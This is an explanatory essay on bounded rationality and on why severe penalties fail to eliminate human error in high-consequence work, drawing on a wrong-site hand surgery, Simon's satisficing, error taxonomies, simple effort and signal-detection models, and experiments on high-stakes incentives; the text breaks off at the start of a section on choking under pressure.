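# Why severe penalties do not eliminate human error: bounded rationality in high-consequence work

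## What are the limits of human reasoning, and what kinds of error do they produce?

Bounded rationality means choosing and reasoning with limited time, information, attention and memory, so that even a well-motivated person falls short of the best choice. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to replace the perfectly calculating agent of economic theory. It applies to work in which an error can kill someone or end a career, such as surgery, flying or running a nuclear reactor. Courts, regulators and employers punish errors in this work with penalties such as fines, lawsuits, dismissal and prosecution, partly because they expect people who fear a loss to take more care, but most people who do this work are already careful and still make errors.

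### A wrong operation in Boston

In 2008 David Ring, a hand surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, did the wrong operation on a 65-year-old woman. She had come for a trigger finger release, which frees a finger that sticks when it bends. Ring instead did a carpal tunnel release, which takes pressure off a nerve by cutting a ligament at the base of the palm. Ring writes in *About My Error* that he had done the correct procedure hundreds of times, and he was already one of the hospital's advocates for safety.

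In WHYY's *Anatomy of a medical mistake*, Ring says the error began that morning, before he reached the hospital. He had six operations ahead of him, three medium-sized ones under full anaesthesia and three small ones under local, two of which were carpal tunnel releases. In his head he simplified the list to three medium-sized operations and three carpal tunnels. A few hours later he examined the woman's finger and, because no interpreter was free, talked her through the consent form in Spanish himself, which should have corrected his mistake. But another patient, who had a near-phobic fear of the anaesthetic injection, broke down after her surgery and again in recovery, and Ring stopped to calm her both times. He then went to his last case determined to do the best carpal tunnel release he had ever done.

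Several things could still have stopped him. A backed-up schedule had moved the operation to another room, and the nurse who had done the preoperative check did not move with it. The new room had no tourniquet, and the circulating nurse fell behind while looking for one. The alcohol wash removed the surgeon's pen mark from the arm (also reported in WBUR's *Oops! Mass. General Surgeon Openly Admits Performing Wrong Surgery*, 2010). The nurse heard Ring chatting with the patient in Spanish and took this for the time-out, the pause in which a surgical team confirms the patient, the procedure and the site. Accounts of the time-out conflict. WHYY reports that the team never held one, while Ring wrote that they held it too early, before prepping and draping the patient, under a policy that did not require everyone to stop. In both accounts, nobody confirmed the procedure just before the first cut.

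About a quarter of an hour after the operation, as he prepared to dictate his report, Ring realised what he had done. He apologised to the patient and, with her agreement, did the right operation. When he saw the director of the operating rooms coming down the corridor he expected a shouting and a suspension. (The director asked him how he was.)

It is hard to say what further incentive Ring could have had to avoid the error. He stood to lose his patient's trust, his reputation and, for a time, his permission to operate, and he was the person who told colleagues to be careful. He was also trying hard, but he had resolved to do an excellent carpal tunnel release, which was the wrong operation.

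Other surgeons have made the same substitution. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, which analyses reports from the state's hospitals and surgical centres, counted 34 hand procedures at the wrong site between July 2004 and June 2013. In nine of them, the surgeon made the incision for a carpal tunnel release when the planned operation was a trigger finger release.

### Simon's bounded rationality

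The theory that Simon wanted to replace has trouble with a day like Ring's. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described the "economic man" of the textbooks as someone with clear and copious knowledge of his situation, a stable order of preferences, and the skill to calculate which of his options takes him highest on that order. He then wrote out what the calculation involves. There is a set *A* of possible actions. Each action *a* can lead to any of a set of outcomes $S_a$, each outcome *s* has a probability $P_a(s)$ of following from that action, and each has a value $V(s)$. The full optimiser takes the action with the highest expected value:

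$$\max_{a \in A} \sum_{s \in S_a} V(s)\,P_a(s)$$

To maximize expected utility, a person has to know every possible outcome of every action and assign each outcome a value and a probability. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this when a choice is at all complex.

Simon proposed two simplifications that make the problem manageable. People consider only some of the actions open to them, and they sort outcomes coarsely, often as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Psychologists call the boundary between the two an aspiration level. A person then examines options one at a time and takes the first that clears the boundary. Simon's example is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. He takes the first offer above that and never finds out whether somebody would have paid $25,000. His aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they don't.

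In an appendix, Simon worked out what the seller would need to know to set the best price. The best price to accept on any given day equals the sale price he can expect if he holds out. To calculate it, he needs virtually complete information about the probability of offers on every later day. A real seller starts high, watches what offers come in and adjusts. Looking for a good option instead of the best one can enormously reduce the thinking required. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in two test positions.

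A 1956 sequel named this procedure "satisficing" and examined the role of the environment. An organism with limited abilities can get by on simple rules if the structure of its environment suits them. Simon later compared the mind and the task environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since neither cuts alone. Ring's morning shorthand is an example. "Three carpal tunnels" was a nearly accurate summary of his list, and it would probably have done no harm if the nurse and room had stayed the same and the mark had remained on the skin. By late afternoon he was considering only one operation, and nothing around him reminded him of the other.

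Simon remarked in 1985 that "bounded rationality is not irrationality." Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) quote him in *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research, and conclude that whether satisficing is a defect depends on the environment. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising when a person knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but it can outperform more complex strategies when nobody can list the outcomes in advance or the problem is too large for any mind or machine to solve.

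Many economists still treat the boundedly rational person as an optimiser, one who takes the effort of thinking into account when making a decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. Under strict theory, he should compute the digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. On the economists' reading, he guesses because guessing takes little effort, and he would compute the digit if the prize were large enough. But if he has only ten seconds and no paper, the size of the prize makes no difference. Higher stakes should therefore reduce errors that come from saving effort, but not those that come from a capacity limit, which is a ceiling on what a person can attend to, hold in mind or work out in a given time, however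 hard they try.

### How much a person can hold in mind

One limit that psychologists have measured in detail is the capacity of working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. George Miller estimated this capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later proposed about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that means something to the person remembering it. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* puts the limit at four items, plus or minus one, when experimenters minimize grouping and help from long-term memory.

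Working memory capacity varies with the material. People can repeat back about eight digits or about six concrete words, but they retain only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Researchers still disagree about what to count as a unit. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare Cowan's four units with a rival model's seven. In one task, they showed displays for either a long or a short time. People's estimated capacity was the same in both conditions once their model accounted for the extra acts of attention that a long display permits. The dispute matters little for the question of penalties, because both four and seven are small compared with the number of things a surgeon has to keep track of in a busy afternoon.

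Experts work around the limit by chunking. Training lets them fit more into each chunk, so a surgeon can hold a whole procedure in mind under one name. But chunking can also lose important details. Ring seems to have chunked a day's schedule in this way with "three carpal tunnels", a label that covered three patients but left out the detail that distinguished the third.

Two other limits concern attention. When two signals arrive close together and each calls for a different response, the second response comes late. The usual explanation is that people cannot choose both responses at once, so they make the second choice after the first. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, lasts only a fraction of a second, but it can be serious at the controls of a vehicle. People concentrating hard on one thing can also fail to notice another in plain view, because concentrating on one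 thing takes attention away from the rest.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason classified errors by the point at which they arise, and safety specialists in medicine and industry have largely adopted his scheme. He first separated failures in carrying out a plan from failures in the plan itself. *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a comparison of medical definitions, notes that Reason originally used "error" only for the first kind and called the second a "mistake". Later writers call both errors. Failures in carrying out a plan are either slips or lapses. A slip is an action other than the one intended, usually caused by a failure of attention, and a lapse is a failure of memory, such as leaving out a step. A violation is a knowing departure from a rule.

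A nurse preparing an injection can go wrong in several ways. If she reaches for the right vial but picks up the one beside it, that is a slip. If a colleague interrupts her with a question and she then forgets to dilute the drug, that is a lapse. If she draws up the dose she intended but calculated it believing the patient's weight was in kilograms when it was in pounds, that is a mistake. If she knows that the hospital requires a second nurse to check the dose but goes ahead alone because everyone is busy, that is a violation. The patient may come to the same harm in all four cases, but only in the last did the nurse knowingly break a rule, and even then she did not want to give a wrong dose.

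These distinctions are not obvious to outsiders. *Integrating patient safety education into early medical education* describes a course that tested students on them. Before the course, 88% identified a surgeon hurrying the team past a time-out as a violation, but only 24% recognised a wrongly recorded drug allergy as a slip. Afterwards, 61% recognised the slip. Ring told WHYY that people tend to assume anyone who makes an error is sloppy or inattentive, which is consistent with the students' difficulty with slips.

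Experience does not prevent slips and lapses, and to some extent it makes them possible. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, which applies the scheme of Britain's Health and Safety Executive to accidents in South Korea, places them in very familiar tasks that a person can carry out without conscious attention. A beginner who has to think about every movement is less likely to make these errors but more likely to make others. The study attributed 41 of 55 chemical accidents in South Korea between 2010 and 2017 to human failure, which includes violations as well as errors.

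*Prescribing errors by junior doctors* reports that some of the errors it examined fitted more than one category. Ring's error does too. He did the operation he intended to do, but the plan was wrong, so by definition he made a mistake. Yet he had known the right plan a few hours earlier and forgotten it, which is a lapse. It was hardly a violation, since according to WHYY the hospital was still a month away from formally adopting the time-out protocol. The category matters because the prospect of a penalty can influence the decision to break a rule that a violation involves, and a slip involves no such decision.

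### Three kinds of stakes and two forms of the thesis

Stakes are everything a person stands to gain or lose from the outcome of their actions, and they come in three kinds. A reward is something the person gains by doing well, such as a bonus or a promotion. A penalty is a loss that someone else imposes because of an error, which requires them to notice the error, trace it to a person and choose to punish. Ring's hospital could have punished him but chose not to. Direct harm is a loss that the error itself causes the person who made it, whether or not anyone else notices.

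Rock climbers make errors even when they risk direct harm to themselves. In 1989 Lynn Hill, one of the best free climbers in the world, fell 72 feet from a cliff in France. She told the magazine *Outside* that she had got distracted and forgotten to finish tying her knot. A tree broke her fall and she escaped with a dislocated elbow. She had this lapse even though no court could have threatened her with anything worse than the fall. The American Alpine Club's *Fall on Rock* describes her accident alongside that of a climber who knew that she had left less than two inches of rope beyond her knot. This climber did not feel like retying it, had got away with it before, and skipped the check with her partner. The knot came undone and she broke a bone in her foot. Her error was much closer to a violation, so the prospect of direct harm does not reliably prevent violations either.

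The claim that penalties do not eliminate human error has a weak form, that some error remains however severe the penalties are, and a strong form, that penalties barely change the amount of error. Someone who believes that people get things right when the stakes are high enough rejects even the weak form.

Stories like Ring's and Hill's support the weak form but provide almost no evidence for the strong one. Nobody recorded the knots that Hill checked twice because she was afraid of falling. The report of nine wrong incisions in Pennsylvania also doesn't count the trigger finger releases that went as planned, or those that a worried surgeon stopped to confirm. Testing the strong form requires comparing the same work under heavier and lighter penalties and counting actual errors, since people who fear punishment may report fewer. The result could also differ by kind of error, with violations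 falling and slips staying the same. A penalty that halved the number of wrong-site operations would refute the strong form but not the weak one.

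## What can a penalty change in a person's performance, and what can it not?

A person who fears a penalty can try harder, report a fault on weaker evidence, follow a rule they would otherwise have broken, or leave the job. Simple models show how far these responses can reduce errors, and what must be true for some errors to remain despite all of them. The numbers in the models are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

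### Effort with a floor

Suppose that a person's chance of making an error falls as they put in more effort, but never below some floor. One formula with this shape is

$$p(e) = f + (p_0 - f)\exp(-ke)$$

where $e$ is effort, $p_0$ is the chance of error without any special effort, $f$ is the floor and $k$ measures how quickly effort reduces error. Each unit of effort costs the person $c$, in time, tiredness or other work left undone, and each error costs them a penalty $P$. To keep their total expected loss, $P\,p(e) + ce$, as low as possible, they should add effort until one more unit costs as much as it saves in expected penalties. At that point, the chance of error above the floor is

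$$p(e) - f = \frac{c}{kP}$$

Suppose a person makes errors 5% of the time without special effort, the floor is 1%, and $c/k$ equals 1. A penalty below 25 has no effect, because the burden of any extra effort would outweigh the reduction in the expected penalty. A penalty of 100 reduces the error rate from 5% to 2%, a penalty of 1,000 reduces it to 1.1%, and a penalty of 10,000 reduces it to 1.01%. Each of these tenfold increases produces the same amount of extra effort, but the first lowers the error rate by 0.9 percentage points and the second by only 0.09.

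The person's expected losses keep growing as the penalty rises. With a penalty of 100, they can expect to lose 2 per task in penalties, half of it for errors that no amount of effort would have prevented. With a penalty of 10,000, they can expect to lose 101 per task, 100 of it for those unavoidable errors.

Economists who study accident law have long suspected that such a floor exists. In *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, the law professor Mark Grady (1994) quotes the economist Peter Diamond's view that people will sometimes be careless "no matter how much effort they invest in trying to be careful." The formula cannot prove this, because it also allows $f$ to be zero. In that case, the same three penalties would give error rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and a severe enough penalty would nearly eliminate error.

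### Misses and false alarms

Much high-consequence work consists of deciding whether something is wrong. A radiologist looks for a tumour on a scan, and an inspector looks for a crack in a turbine blade. Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory, in which every item gives the observer an impression of some strength. Faulty items give stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength of impression at which the observer reports a fault. *Beyond detection rate*, which includes a primer on the theory, distinguishes a miss, which is a failure to report a real fault, from a false alarm, which is a report of a fault that isn't there.

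An observer who lowers the criterion will miss fewer faults and raise more false alarms. The best criterion depends on how common faults are and how much each error costs. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, centred on 0 for sound items and on $d'$ for faulty ones, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

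Imagine an inspector with a $d'$ of 2 who examines 10,000 items, of which 100 are faulty. The table shows how many errors she makes as the penalty for a miss rises, if she uses the best criterion for each penalty.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Misses among 100 faulty items | False alarms among 9,900 sound items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 56 (56%) | about 160 (1.6%) |
| 100 times | 16 (16%) | about 1,580 (16%) |
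| 1,000 times | about 2 (1.6%) | about 5,560 (56%) |

Under the highest penalty, the inspector misses far fewer faulty items but rejects more than half of the sound ones. She is no better at telling the two apart. The first tenfold increase in the penalty adds about 36 false alarms for every miss it prevents, and the second adds about 280. Her total errors rise from just over 200 to more than 5,500. A regulator who counted only misses would overlook the false alarms and think that the penalty had worked extremely well.

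Accepting more false alarms to reduce misses can still be worthwhile. If a miss brings down an aircraft and a false alarm means a second look at a turbine blade, 280 false alarms are acceptable. The trade is a bad one when the penalty makes misses far worse for the inspector than for everyone else, or when someone else bears the burden of the false alarms, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary scan for fear of a lawsuit.

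Higher sensitivity reduces both misses and false alarms. If the inspector's $d'$ were 3 instead of 2 and a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she would miss about 7% of the faulty items and reject about 7% of the sound ones. Better lighting or training might raise her sensitivity this much. A penalty could do so only through effort, by making her look longer or more closely, and only until she reached the limit of what she can see.

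In experiments, people shift their criterion when they have a reason to, but not as far as they should. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested roughly 200 people in each of several conditions, some of which varied the rewards for different answers, while others varied what people had reason to expect. People shifted their criterion in every condition but stopped short of the point that would have earned them the most. One possible reason, discussed in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, is that people misjudge how common targets are, the consequences of errors, or how closely the targets resemble everything else. A real inspector would therefore probably respond to a penalty less than the inspector in the table does.

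Professional tennis provides an example from outside the laboratory. From 2006, many tournaments let players challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. If the call was wrong, the official was overruled in public. A wrong "out" call was more awkward to reverse than a wrong "in" call, because it had already stopped the rally and the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it.

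Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' first calls in 109 matches without algorithmic review and 589 matches with it. When a ball landed less than 20 mm outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" more often under review, by 8.6 percentage points. When it landed less than 20 mm inside the line, they wrongly called it "out" less often, by 4.1 points. They had become more reluctant to call a good ball out, the error that causes arguments. For all balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 points, but this change was not statistically significant.

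Tournaments were not assigned to review at random, and Almog and colleagues' estimates became less precise when they compared only events observed both with and without it. But officials also changed their calls within a single match, leaning away from the type of error they had just made once it was publicly reversed. Weak evidence suggests that review also made them more accurate on shots other than serves, where errors fell by 2.3 points. Errors on serves barely changed, perhaps because extra care helps only when the ball is slow enough to leave time for it.

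### A thousand chances to make an error

Even a very low error rate makes an error likely if a person repeats the task often enough. If each action goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in $n$ actions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If errors are independent, a person with an error rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 actions. A penalty that halved the error rate would reduce that chance to 39%. Reducing it to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 actions.

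In the effort model, a person facing a penalty of 100 with an error rate of 2% has an even chance of making at least one error within about 34 tasks. If the penalty is a hundred times larger, the number of tasks rises to about 68.

Errors in real work are not fully independent, since a tired or distracted person may make several in an afternoon. If errors cluster on bad days, more stretches of 1,000 actions will contain none, so the chance of at least one error in a stretch is lower than 63%. But the average is still one error per 1,000 actions.

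Drivers make many errors that have no consequences. Grady cites an estimate, originally from a 1962 book by Leslie Norman, that a driver makes 20 decisions a mile and one error every two miles, but has a near collision only once every 500 miles and a collision once every 61,000. That is about 30,000 errors for each collision. If drivers are penalized only after a collision, nearly all their errors go unpunished, and the one that is punished may be no worse than the rest.

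### Why deterrence needs a choice

The economic theory of deterrence treats an offence as a decision. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. He meant this to cover traffic violations and tax evasion as well as robbery and murder. In its simplest form, a person breaks a rule if

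$$b > qP$$

where $b$ is what they gain by breaking it, $q$ is the probability of punishment and $P$ is the penalty. A nurse who gives an injection without the second check that her hospital requires saves some time, and she may weigh this against the chance that someone finds out. The hospital can deter her by raising either $q$ or $P$. Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally think that a change in the probability has more effect than a change in the punishment.

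A slip doesn't fit this formula, because a nurse who picks up the wrong vial gains nothing from it and never weighed a gain against the penalty.

A penalty can influence the nurse's earlier decisions, such as how much to sleep, whether to keep similar vials in separate trays and whether to answer a colleague's question while preparing the drug. These decisions are part of what "effort" stands for in the effort model, and they explain why penalties can reduce slips even though nobody decides to make one. But good decisions don't guarantee that she will make no slips, because a rested nurse with a tidy trolley can still pick up the wrong vial.

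She can also stop giving injections. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Grady quotes, considered a ban on absent-mindedly taking one's eyes off the road. He argued that if drivers cannot control such lapses, a very severe penalty will make them give up driving. The effort model gives the same result. With a penalty of 100, the effort and expected penalties for a task total about 3.4. With a penalty of 10,000, they total about 107, and anyone who values the task at less than that will refuse it. If the task is an operation, there will be fewer surgical errors, but some patients who needed surgery will go without.

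In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, Cooter and Porat argue that reasonable people lapse from time to time, and that making them pay for reasonable lapses distorts how much care they take. It can also lead them to switch to activities less prone to lapses, even when the switch is inefficient.

### Grady's compliance errors

Grady began with a puzzle about negligence, the legal term for failing to take reasonable care. American courts often judge it by a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they leave out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Someone who has to pay for the harm should always take the precaution, because it is cheaper. From this reasoning, economists had worked out the conditions under which nobody would be negligent, yet drivers who know they should look for pedestrians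 sometimes fail to look.

Grady distinguishes the precautions a person ought to take from how consistently the person takes them. He gives the example of an airline deciding how often to inspect its cargo doors. Suppose one inspection before each take-off is worth the cost and a second is not. The airline should then inspect once per take-off, but over a lifetime of inspections even a reasonable person may forget once or twice, which Grady calls a compliance error. He argues that perfect consistency costs more than the sum of the individual inspections, so a sensible person accepts a low rate of error. Tennis champions also accept some errors, because a player who tried never to miss an easy ball would have to play too cautiously to win.

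Courts usually make no allowance for occasional lapses. In a 1931 case, *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co.*, an employee had to brake each roller coaster car by hand before a curve. He missed one, the car left the track, and the court held that the miss was negligence in itself. A surgeon who forgets to count the sponges cannot plead an innocent mistake either. But a Colorado lawyer who forgot to file a client's claim before the deadline told the jury that he had made a mistake, and won. The appeal court agreed that lawyers are not required to be infallible. Grady suspected that courts apply the roller coaster rule much more often, though he described his evidence as modest. In his view, negligence law contains a "pocket of strict liability", in which people pay for errors that even a reasonable person makes. Drivers seem to understand this, because they buy insurance against their own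 negligence without intending to be negligent.

Paul Heald disputed part of this in *Mindlessness and Nondurable Precautions*, arguing that courts do take the effort of remembering into account and that juries may find that a reasonable person forgot. He also pointed out that a precaution may take very little effort once it becomes automatic. But people make slips and lapses mostly in familiar routines, so a precaution can be almost effortless and still fail.

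Grady is a natural source for the view that penalties cannot eliminate error, but his argument differs from Diamond's. Diamond thought that some carelessness remains at any level of effort. Grady found it unhelpful to say that drivers fail to look because they randomly fail to look, and he explained most lapses by the heavy burden of being consistent. If that burden is the whole explanation, a large enough penalty should make people take it on.

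### Whether attention has a ceiling or only a price

Economists have modelled both possibilities using theories of rational inattention. In these models, people choose what to pay attention to, and the models measure attention by how much it reduces a person's uncertainty.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, assume that a person can buy as much information as they like at a constant price, $\lambda$, per unit. Take a choice between two options that are equally likely to be right, where a correct answer is worth $S$ more than a wrong one. Their formula then gives

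$$\text{chance of error} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(S/\lambda)}$$

When the stakes $S$ are twice $\lambda$, the person is wrong about 12% of the time. When the stakes are ten times higher, the person is wrong about twice in a billion choices. The error rate approaches zero as the stakes grow, which reduces Simon's bounded rationality to people not caring enough.

In Christopher Sims's 2003 model, as Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) formulate it in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, a person chooses the best available strategy that requires taking in no more than a fixed amount of information, $C$. Settling a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit of information. Someone who can take in only half a bit will be wrong about 11% of the time, whether a dollar or a life is at stake. Higher stakes on one question may draw attention away from others, but they cannot increase the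 total amount of information the person can take in.

For some error to survive any penalty, there must therefore be something like Sims's ceiling on how much information a person can process, or another cause, which could be false confidence. In a model where people can get more information through effort, they make that effort to resolve a doubt. David Ring, the surgeon in Boston, seems to have had no doubt about which operation he was doing. Someone who gives no weight to the possibility of being wrong has no reason to make the effort to check, however much depends on the answer.

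Caplin and colleagues tested the idea of a fixed ceiling with data from earlier experiments that varied the reward for a correct answer. If people have a fixed capacity and use it as well as they can, they should be equally accurate at every level of reward. In one task, 52 people judged whether a display of 100 balls contained 49 or 51 red ones. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 75% as the reward for a correct answer went from a 5% chance of winning $40 to a 95% chance. In another, 81 people said how many dots, from 38 to 42, were on a screen. Their accuracy was about 48% in the lowest quarter of rewards and about 71% in the highest. People also got better at judging which of two shapes was more common as the reward rose. These results count against a fixed ceiling, at least in this range of rewards, and support the ordinary belief that people do better when they have more to gain.

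But when the same 81 people judged the size of an angle, from 35 to 55 degrees in steps of five, higher rewards barely changed their accuracy. They were right about 45% of the time in the lowest quarter of rewards and 44% in the highest. People who are unsure how many dots there are can count them again, but they have no similar way to check their judgment of an angle. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people reach a level of "irreducible uncertainty" in such tasks even when the reward is small.

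Another possibility is that people could have done better but did not think the reward was worth the effort. The most anyone could win on an angle was $20. Much larger stakes would be needed to distinguish people who cannot see the difference from people who have not tried hard enough.

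## Do people reason better when a great deal depends on the answer?

Economists often object that participants in laboratory studies of faulty reasoning had too little to gain from thinking hard. In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler summed up the objection as "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right", and pointed out that researchers could test it. Such a test is expensive because the stakes have to be large for the participants. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in Nairobi, where the researchers could offer students a bonus worth more than a month's income.

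### A month's income for a correct answer

The 1,236 participants first answered two questions for no bonus. They then answered two more, on a different topic, for a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), which is standard for a laboratory experiment, or 13,000 shillings. The larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. The researchers chose the size of the bonus at random for each session, and only one of the two questions, also chosen at random, counted towards it.

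The questions tested for four common errors. In the Cognitive Reflection Test, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

In the Wason selection task, participants choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the rule is that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other, and the cards show 3, 8, green and brown. The right choice is the 8 and the brown card. People often turn over the green card, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its other side, or fail to turn over the brown one.

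The other two errors were base-rate neglect (judging evidence without allowing for how rare something is) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate). The researchers wrote abstract and more familiar versions of the base-rate and card questions, which made six tasks in all. In the familiar version of the card task, participants had to check whether anyone drinking alcohol in a bar was under 18.

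The table gives approximate results for the five tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Task | Average time, small bonus | Average time, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, familiar | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
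| Card task, abstract | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
| Card task, familiar | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |

Students who could win the large bonus tried harder, taking about 40% longer over each question. But their answers improved by a statistically significant amount only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the gain was about 0.2 standard deviations. Error rates with the large bonus still ranged from about 40% to 90%. Anchoring was equally strong with either bonus, with people's estimates about half a point higher for each one-point increase in the irrelevant number.

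These findings are firmer for the abstract questions than for the familiar ones. Enke and colleagues could rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the abstract questions. On the familiar ones, they could rule out only improvements above 14 points for the cards and 18 for base rates, so they may have missed a smaller benefit from the large bonus.

Rewording the card task made far more difference than raising the bonus did. With the small bonus, 19% of answers to the abstract version were right, compared with 59% for the version set in a bar, although both have the same logic. Making the bonus a hundred times larger changed neither figure by more than five percentage points.

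Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who had studied experimental economics to predict the results. These forecasters rightly expected errors to persist, but they overestimated how much the bonuses would help. On average, they thought the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% and the large one would improve it by another 25%.

### Why effort does not solve the mammography problem

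One of the base-rate questions is about breast cancer screening. In the abstract version, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a 40-year-old woman tests positive in a routine screening, how likely is she to have breast cancer?

A common mistake is to answer 80%. To see why this is wrong, imagine 1,000 women. Ten of them have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 9.6%, or about 95, also test positive. There are therefore about 103 positive results, and only eight of them come from women with cancer:

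$$\frac{8}{8+95} \approx 7.8\%$$

The positive result raises the probability of cancer almost eightfold, but it is still probably a false alarm because far more women are healthy than ill.

Suppose a student has answered 80% and a month's income depends on it. If she rereads the question, she will only confirm that the figure of 80% is there. She has no arithmetic to check, because she didn't do any. She will see the mistake only if she thinks of counting the healthy women who test positive, and once she does, the remaining calculation is easy.

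Unlike the other problems, the bat-and-ball problem has a tempting wrong answer that is easy to check. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the two together would cost 120. This is probably why the large bonus helped most on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Enke and colleagues concluded that the other problems depend more on looking at them the right way than on effort. Among students with the same bonus, each extra minute spent on a question was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of getting it right.

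The students might have done better if they had tried even harder. They spent an average of only 72 seconds longer on a question for the chance to win a month's income. One reason may be that they thought they were already right. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their confidence in their answers to the card tasks at 6.2 on average, and this hardly changed with the size of the bonus. But a person who faces a penalty can be just as overconfident, as Ring was when he began the wrong operation.

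In the effort model, these students had a high error floor. A short lesson in counting false alarms could lower it, but a larger bonus would not.

### Tasks in which incentives help

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of pay. Most often, higher pay made no difference to average performance, but in some tasks it clearly helped. They explained this pattern by treating thinking as production that uses labour, which is mental effort, and capital, which is what a person already knows how to do. Higher pay can increase effort immediately, but people build up useful knowledge over days or years, and most experiments last only a few hours.

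Incentives helped most when people already knew what to do and needed only to keep at it, as in clerical work or searching a text for typing errors. They also helped people recall information. In one of the studies, participants learned 28 checks an accountant might look for when auditing a company. Those who earned money for each correct answer recalled 12 on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. But when participants only had to recognise the checks on a list, those paid per answer did only slightly better, averaging 16.3 against 15.8. Searching your memory for longer can bring back something you had forgotten, but looking at an item on a list for longer does little to help you recognise it.

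Money made little difference when a task was very easy or very hard. In one experiment, people heard four digits and repeated them, sometimes adding one to each. When the reward was higher, their pupils widened more, a sign of effort, but they were no more accurate, since they already got 88% right for a low reward. In a notoriously difficult exercise, people bidding for a company did no better when real money was at stake, because hardly anyone could work out the best bid.

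Sometimes incentives made performance worse. In one study, students used grades to predict which of 20 other students had won honours. The researchers gave some of them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them it was hard to beat. Of these students, those with no incentive mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while those paid ten cents for each correct prediction abandoned it more often and got 63% right. Camerer and Hogarth compare this with experts in law, medicine and psychiatry, who often predict less accurately than simple formulas do. A professional who fears being blamed for a bad prediction might likewise trust their own judgement too much.

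Higher pay often made results less variable even when the average stayed the same, probably because fewer people gave careless, extreme answers. Less variable results could be valuable in dangerous work, where one very bad decision may do more harm than many small errors.

Camerer and Hogarth counted how many studies found an effect, and acknowledged that small studies can miss a real one. Researchers who pooled the results of many studies have since found that incentives help a little. Yechiam and Zeif, in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, combined experiments with 2,836 participants and found that incentives raised scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test by 0.21 standard deviations, although an earlier analysis of the same test had found no effect. Cala, Havranek and colleagues, in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, looked at economics research more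 widely and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. They still found a weak average effect in laboratory experiments.

Stakes therefore have some effect on reasoning. But Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which higher pay alone had eliminated an established reasoning error, and the large bonus in Nairobi did not do so either.

### Choking under pressure

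In some experiments, people with more at stake did worse, which psychologists call choking under pressure. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, describes a 2002 experiment in which 87 people in a rural Indian town played six games that tested memory, movement and problem-solving. Depending on the group, a player could win up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees in each game. The average person in rural India consumed goods worth about 495 rupees a month.

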